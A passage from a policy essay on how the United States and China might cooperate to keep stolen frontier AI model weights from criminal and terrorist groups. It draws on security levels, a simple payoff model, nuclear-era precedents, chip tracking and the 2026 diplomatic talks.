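Suppose China demands that American companies reach level 3 and stay there. The companies would have to stop criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not a determined state. This may look like a modest request, since Hendrycks and colleagues think stopping a superpower's spies is implausible. OpenAI and Anthropic are already close to meeting it.

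Defining the limit would be difficult. RAND bases its levels on the attackers a system can resist, and says that its lists of measures are not a complete standard. A company could adopt every measure listed for level 3 and still leave a gap. The experts also judged that only eight of the 38 methods of attack were feasible for capable states but out of reach for everyone else. States are better at the other methods too, but blocking them to stop criminals would also hinder spies. Strict controls on employees, for example, would catch some people working for a foreign government.

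The limit would also move as AI makes criminals more capable. If companies keep improving their defences to shut criminals out, they may eventually shut out more states as well.

The demand could at least leave out research ideas, which few terrorists could use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate set of five security levels for these ideas and list 44 methods of attack. If the demand covered only the weights, China could still try to keep up by obtaining research ideas, which might make it more willing to accept tighter security for the weights.

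Compliance would also be hard to check. A company can easily dismiss an outside assessment, as the dispute over Anthropic's rating shows. Inspectors with full access would learn more, but Chinese inspectors could pass what they learned to Chinese spies. A neutral team could inspect the company and disclose only whether it had passed, but both governments would have to trust the team.

The team could test the defences by trying to break in with the skills and budget of a criminal group. Even if 20 independent attempts all failed, the true chance of a break-in succeeding could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures. Such tests also provide little evidence about whether an employee will decide to steal the weights next year.

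Both sides would then have to believe that the limit would hold. American officials might expect China to demand more after level 3. China could reduce that fear by stating the test in advance, using only lawful and reversible pressure to enforce it, and publicly ending that pressure when a company passed.

Chinese officials would have the opposite worry, that American companies would not stop at level 3, and they would probably be right. The companies are hiring people who know how foreign spies work, and American think tanks are campaigning for level 5. No president could promise Congress that American laboratories would stay open to Chinese espionage, and no company could justify such a promise to its shareholders.

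Any country can therefore reasonably demand Level 3 as a minimum, and developers should want to meet it for their own sake. But Level 3 cannot also serve as a maximum, so China would have to accept that its spies might later lose access. The United States could make this easier to accept by telling China what its most advanced models can do, through agreed briefings or neutral tests, as part of the voluntary measures that rivals might adopt together. China would then still know something about the project after losing access to the weights. That might reassure a government that mainly feared a surprise, but it would do much less for one that feared a lasting American lead.

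## Cooperation between great powers to keep stolen models from non-state groups

Soviet spies stole secrets from the American atomic bomb project in the 1940s, and the two countries spied on each other's arsenals throughout the Cold War. They still sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together in 1968, and after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, both joined a group of exporters that restricted sales of nuclear equipment. The United States and China could likewise agree to keep AI models from criminal and terrorist groups, even if the United States is ready to steal a Chinese AGI, as CNAS wants it to be.

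A state that has stolen a model wants few others to have it, and must also protect its own cities. A contagious pathogen released in Chicago would probably reach Shanghai, regardless of who made it or whom it was meant to harm.

Rivals have less reason to cooperate against cyberattacks. A gang that used a stolen American model only against American hospitals would do China little direct harm, and some Chinese officials might not mind. Agreement should therefore be easiest on biological weapons, although the evidence that current models help criminals is stronger for cyberattacks.

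### Root's model of shared risk

In the simplest of Root's games between the United States and China, each country does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the contest less stable. It is surprising that repeated play has this effect, because countries that expect to deal with each other again can usually punish cheating. One possible explanation is that a race to AGI could leave one side too far ahead for the other to punish it.

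The invented payoffs in the table illustrate how the accumulating dangers that Root adds last can make cooperation possible. Each country either sabotages the other's projects or cooperates by leaving them alone and helping to keep models from third parties. Each country's sabotage makes a leak to careless groups more likely, which lowers both countries' payoffs by x. Country 1's payoff is listed first.

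| | Country 2 cooperates | Country 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | −x, 4 − x |
| **Country 1 sabotages** | 4 − x, −x | 1 − 2x, 1 − 2x |

If x is zero, a country gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage and get 1, although each could have had 3 by cooperating. If x is greater than 1, a country loses more from the added danger than it gains from the sabotage, so both cooperate.

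The size of x depends on how long the danger lasts. Nobody can recall a leaked model, so one leak adds some risk every year from then on. Let h be the extra chance of a catastrophe each year, L the loss from a catastrophe, and δ the value of next year's gains compared with this year's. For small risks,

x = hL / (1 − δ)

If L is 100 and δ is 0.9, cooperation is better once one country's sabotage adds more than 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe. If the danger lasted only one year, the threshold would be 1 percentage point.

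Cooperation requires both governments to take the danger seriously. If h is 0.2%, x is 2 for a government that puts the loss at 100 but only 0.8 for one that puts it at 40. The less worried government would still sabotage. They also have to cooperate early. Once a model has leaked widely, more sabotage hardly adds to the danger, so x falls towards zero and the countries return to the original contest.

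### What the nuclear precedents offer

In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the US Congress set aside up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme, named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, paid to cut up missiles and bombers and store warheads more safely. It also supported civilian research by weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills abroad. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the Soviet warheads on their territory. The work in Russia shrank after 2012, when Moscow refused to renew the original agreement. Most of the remaining work ended after relations collapsed over Ukraine in 2014.

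The Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, would be harder to apply to China's AI models. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and had weapons it no longer wanted, whereas China is rich and wants to keep its models. Inspectors could also watch a Russian crew saw a bomber in half, but watching someone delete a model would not show that no copies remain. The approach might still suit laboratories in third countries that have capable models and small security budgets. The United States and China could both pay to protect those laboratories without opening their own to each other.

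UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, guard related materials and control exports. China voted for it after the sponsors dropped a reference to intercepting ships, which suggests that rivals can agree more easily on duties at home than on the use of force abroad. The resolution covers technology on national control lists that could help design or produce such weapons, so governments could arguably bring some model weights under it by listing them, without negotiating a new treaty. The resolution would still not cover models that are dangerous only because they can be used for hacking, and the committee that oversees it can't punish a state that ignores it.

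A. Q. Khan's case is closer to the theft of a model. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private suppliers. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities used American and British intelligence to divert a ship to an Italian port, where they found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Several countries prosecuted Khan's suppliers. Pakistan pardoned Khan and never let foreign investigators question him directly.

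Cooperation broke up Khan's network because centrifuge parts are bulky and take specialised factories to make. It was less effective against the network's files. Swiss investigators found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. Switzerland destroyed the files it found, but nobody could be sure there were no other copies. Other copies of a stolen model might also exist, and anyone holding one would not need to build centrifuges before using it.

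American officials have also considered helping rivals secure their nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its own weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads.

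The general idea of a lock was safe to share because it made a Soviet accident less likely without making Soviet missiles better. The detailed design was more sensitive. The same distinction may apply to AI security. Advice on screening staff or isolating servers reveals little, but working software from a leading laboratory could show a rival how that laboratory defends itself. Even general advice would make American espionage harder if Chinese companies followed it, so officials who hoped to steal a Chinese AGI would have a reason to withhold that advice.

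### Warnings and shared intelligence

If criminals stole a frontier model and nobody outside the company knew, other countries might learn of the theft four months later, from the first attack. A prompt warning would give them those four months to patch software, watch for purchases of laboratory equipment and alert the companies that make DNA to order. The warning would have to describe what the model can do and how much hardware it needs, but could leave out how the thieves got in.

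A precedent for reporting stolen models is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. Reporting a stolen model would be more embarrassing, because the developer's government would be admitting poor security. It might also fear that the news would provoke the strike it wanted to avoid.

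A state that had itself stolen the model would face an even worse choice. If criminals took China's secret copy of an American model, China could warn the United States only by revealing that it had one. The two governments could agree in advance not to treat a warning as a confession or demand to know where the copy came from. American officials would probably work out its origin anyway, but the agreement might make them less likely to punish China for the warning.

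The source of a leak would remain uncertain. If three organisations held the same model and it turned up on a criminal's servers, each could blame the others. Investigators could still look for the criminals while governments argued about who had been careless, provided the warning system kept the search separate from the dispute.

Hostile governments sometimes share intelligence about terrorists. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Donald Trump for a CIA tip that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning to attack concert halls and other gatherings in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall. A warning about a stolen model would be harder to believe than either of these, because the recipient might suspect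 that the sender was trying to trick it into shutting down its own computers.

### Limiting where a stolen model can run

Governments could also try to keep hardware from thieves. Servers at known locations can help verify where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres from the server. Regular checks could reveal that chips sold to Malaysia were now somewhere else.

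The checks would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and China already distrusts the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked whether the company's H20 chips had hidden tracking or shut-off functions. Nvidia denied it. The suspicion is similar to Pakistan's about American nuclear locks. Each country could track its own chips and share only reports of missing ones.

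Chip tracking would be most useful against someone who wanted to run thousands of copies of a stolen model. A group that needed only 16 chips could buy older ones without tracking.

Cloud companies in both countries could refuse service to known holders of stolen models. Governments would circulate the names of suspected buyers and ways of recognising the stolen models. Companies would need to recognise a model by its behaviour as well as by a simple digital fingerprint of the file, because any change to the file alters the fingerprint. That would mean inspecting what customers run, which honest customers would dislike. Checking the identity of anyone who rents many chips would be less intrusive but would miss small groups.

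These measures would not stop all misuse, but a gang limited to one copy of a stolen model could attack fewer companies at once than a gang with 1,000 copies.

### Sheltered criminals and published weights

Some governments tolerate criminals as long as they rob foreigners. After ransomware gangs disrupted American companies in 2021, President Joe Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against those operating from Russia. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of the REvil gang and said it had done so at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation soon ended.

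An agreement between the United States and China would not bind Russia or North Korea, whose own agencies steal cryptocurrency. China has some influence over both as their most important trading partner, but it would have to decide that keeping AI from criminals was worth a dispute with a friendly government. It might do so after an attack on Chinese banks, but would probably be less willing if a theft had so far hurt only Americans.

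Some Chinese companies release their models openly, and guarding a model against thieves achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous one a few months later. An agreement could therefore ban companies from releasing the weights of any model with expert skills in virology, while leaving them free to publish models without those skills.

"Expert" would need a careful definition. On a test that virologists helped write in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields. By that standard, openly available models probably already exceed expert level. But the laboratory trial with novices showed that good answers don't reliably lead to good laboratory work, so testers would also need to measure how much a model helps people complete real tasks. Companies could then remove the dangerous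 knowledge from a model, or leave it out of training, before publishing the model, although fine-tuning can restore some abilities.

Outsiders could check compliance with this ban more easily than with most AI agreements, because nobody can publish a model secretly, and anyone could download a published model and test it. But terrorists could download it too, so the two governments would need to agree on tests for companies to run before release. China would also give up more than the United States, since its companies have gained many users by publishing their best models. It might want access to American models or chips in return.

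### The "dead zone" for arms control

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why AI in general is difficult to inspect. Arms control works best for technologies whose military uses look different from their civilian ones, or which a country keeps in a few separate places. An inspector at a nuclear power plant, for example, learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft. AI has neither advantage, because the same model can plan deliveries or military supply lines, and it may run throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would have to examine so much that they would learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and consider proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed.

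*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar difficulty that limited a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley adds that better tools may not settle such disputes over AI, because software that spots violations better will also extract more secrets from the same records.

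Vaynman and Volpe would keep military uses of AI recognisable rather than try to limit AI itself. They note that governments have made technologies easier to tell apart before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so observers could distinguish them at a glance.

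For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree that military systems must carry a verifiable digital watermark, run on distinct hardware, or record their reasoning in a form people can check. Countries that wanted the members' military AI would have to accept the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose such standards alone, and think an agreement with China would also be too narrow, because other states and private companies matter too much.

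They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. AI companies might likewise accept rules to keep government customers or to benefit from enforcement that only governments can provide.

The proposed cartel can work only if being first to AGI would not let one state eliminate its rivals, cheating would bring only small or short-lived advantages, and the rules would not expose companies' secrets. A government that expected a decisive lead from AGI would not believe the first condition holds, so the cartel is least likely to form among states with the strongest motive to seek power through AGI.

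A military watermark would not help stop terrorists from using a stolen commercial model. The club of suppliers is the more useful part of the idea. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Vaynman and Volpe offer as a template, coordinates its members' exports and kept India out of much of the nuclear trade until 2008. A similar group of chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers could refuse to deal with anyone who ran a stolen model. It would need Chinese members, because customers it turned away would otherwise go to Chinese suppliers.

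The dead zone is also less of an obstacle to keeping models from criminals than to limiting rivals' own AI. Countries have a reason to cheat on promises to restrain their armed forces, so their rivals need inspections. But they would mostly want to guard their model weights against criminals even without an agreement. Governments can therefore make a lot of progress on this problem without inspecting each other's laboratories, although their companies may still be careless or reluctant to spend money on security.

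### The talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China discussed such cooperation when Trump visited Beijing in May. Lawder reported for Reuters that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. According to Semafor, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Some Americans saw value in a channel but distrusted China, while others thought talks could backfire, and opinion did not divide neatly by party.

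Asia Times (2026) reported in July that many Chinese commentators were also suspicious, believing that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expecting it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents among the results. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's list calls it AI.

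The stated purpose in May was to keep models from non-state groups, but Xinhua's list does not mention such groups or stolen models. An incident channel could carry a warning about a theft, but only if both sides count a theft as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert.

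Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, a wire report on the speech (2026), adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A ban on releasing dangerous weights would need shared tests, although Bessent did not propose such a ban.

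Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports they agreed that no AI should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement also doesn't address theft. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new restrictions among several threats to the improvement in relations.

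Trump's statements that month left room for a narrow agreement but hardly for a broad one. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg quoted Trump as saying that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. A private arrangement to share warnings about thieves would fit these remarks better than a treaty with inspectors.

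On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The part on disclosing incidents could extend theft warnings to countries outside the talks between Washington and Beijing. But a group that includes Russia and India would probably agree only on general principles, and the American president has just said that he opposes global rules.

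Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make useful progress there just by agreeing that the theft of a frontier model counts as an incident and naming the officials who would take the call if one occurred.

### How much of the incentive to strike would remain

In the earlier example, the striking state and careless groups were both likely to obtain the model. If cooperation kept it from every careless group, the gain from a strike would fall from 171 to 63, far below the cost of 150.

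A government that feared its rival's power much more would still have reason to attack. If it put the loss from an unmatched lead at 1,000 instead of 100, the same success in keeping stolen models from criminals would reduce its gain from attacking only from 333 to 225. Such success doesn't reassure a government that expects its rival to dominate it, or make the rival's laboratory less likely to lose control of what it builds.

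Cooperation could also reduce the danger of a hasty decision. If officials who heard of an intrusion at a rival's laboratory could call their counterparts, learn what the intruders had reached and help to catch them, they would have something to try before a strike, provided they believed what their counterparts told them.
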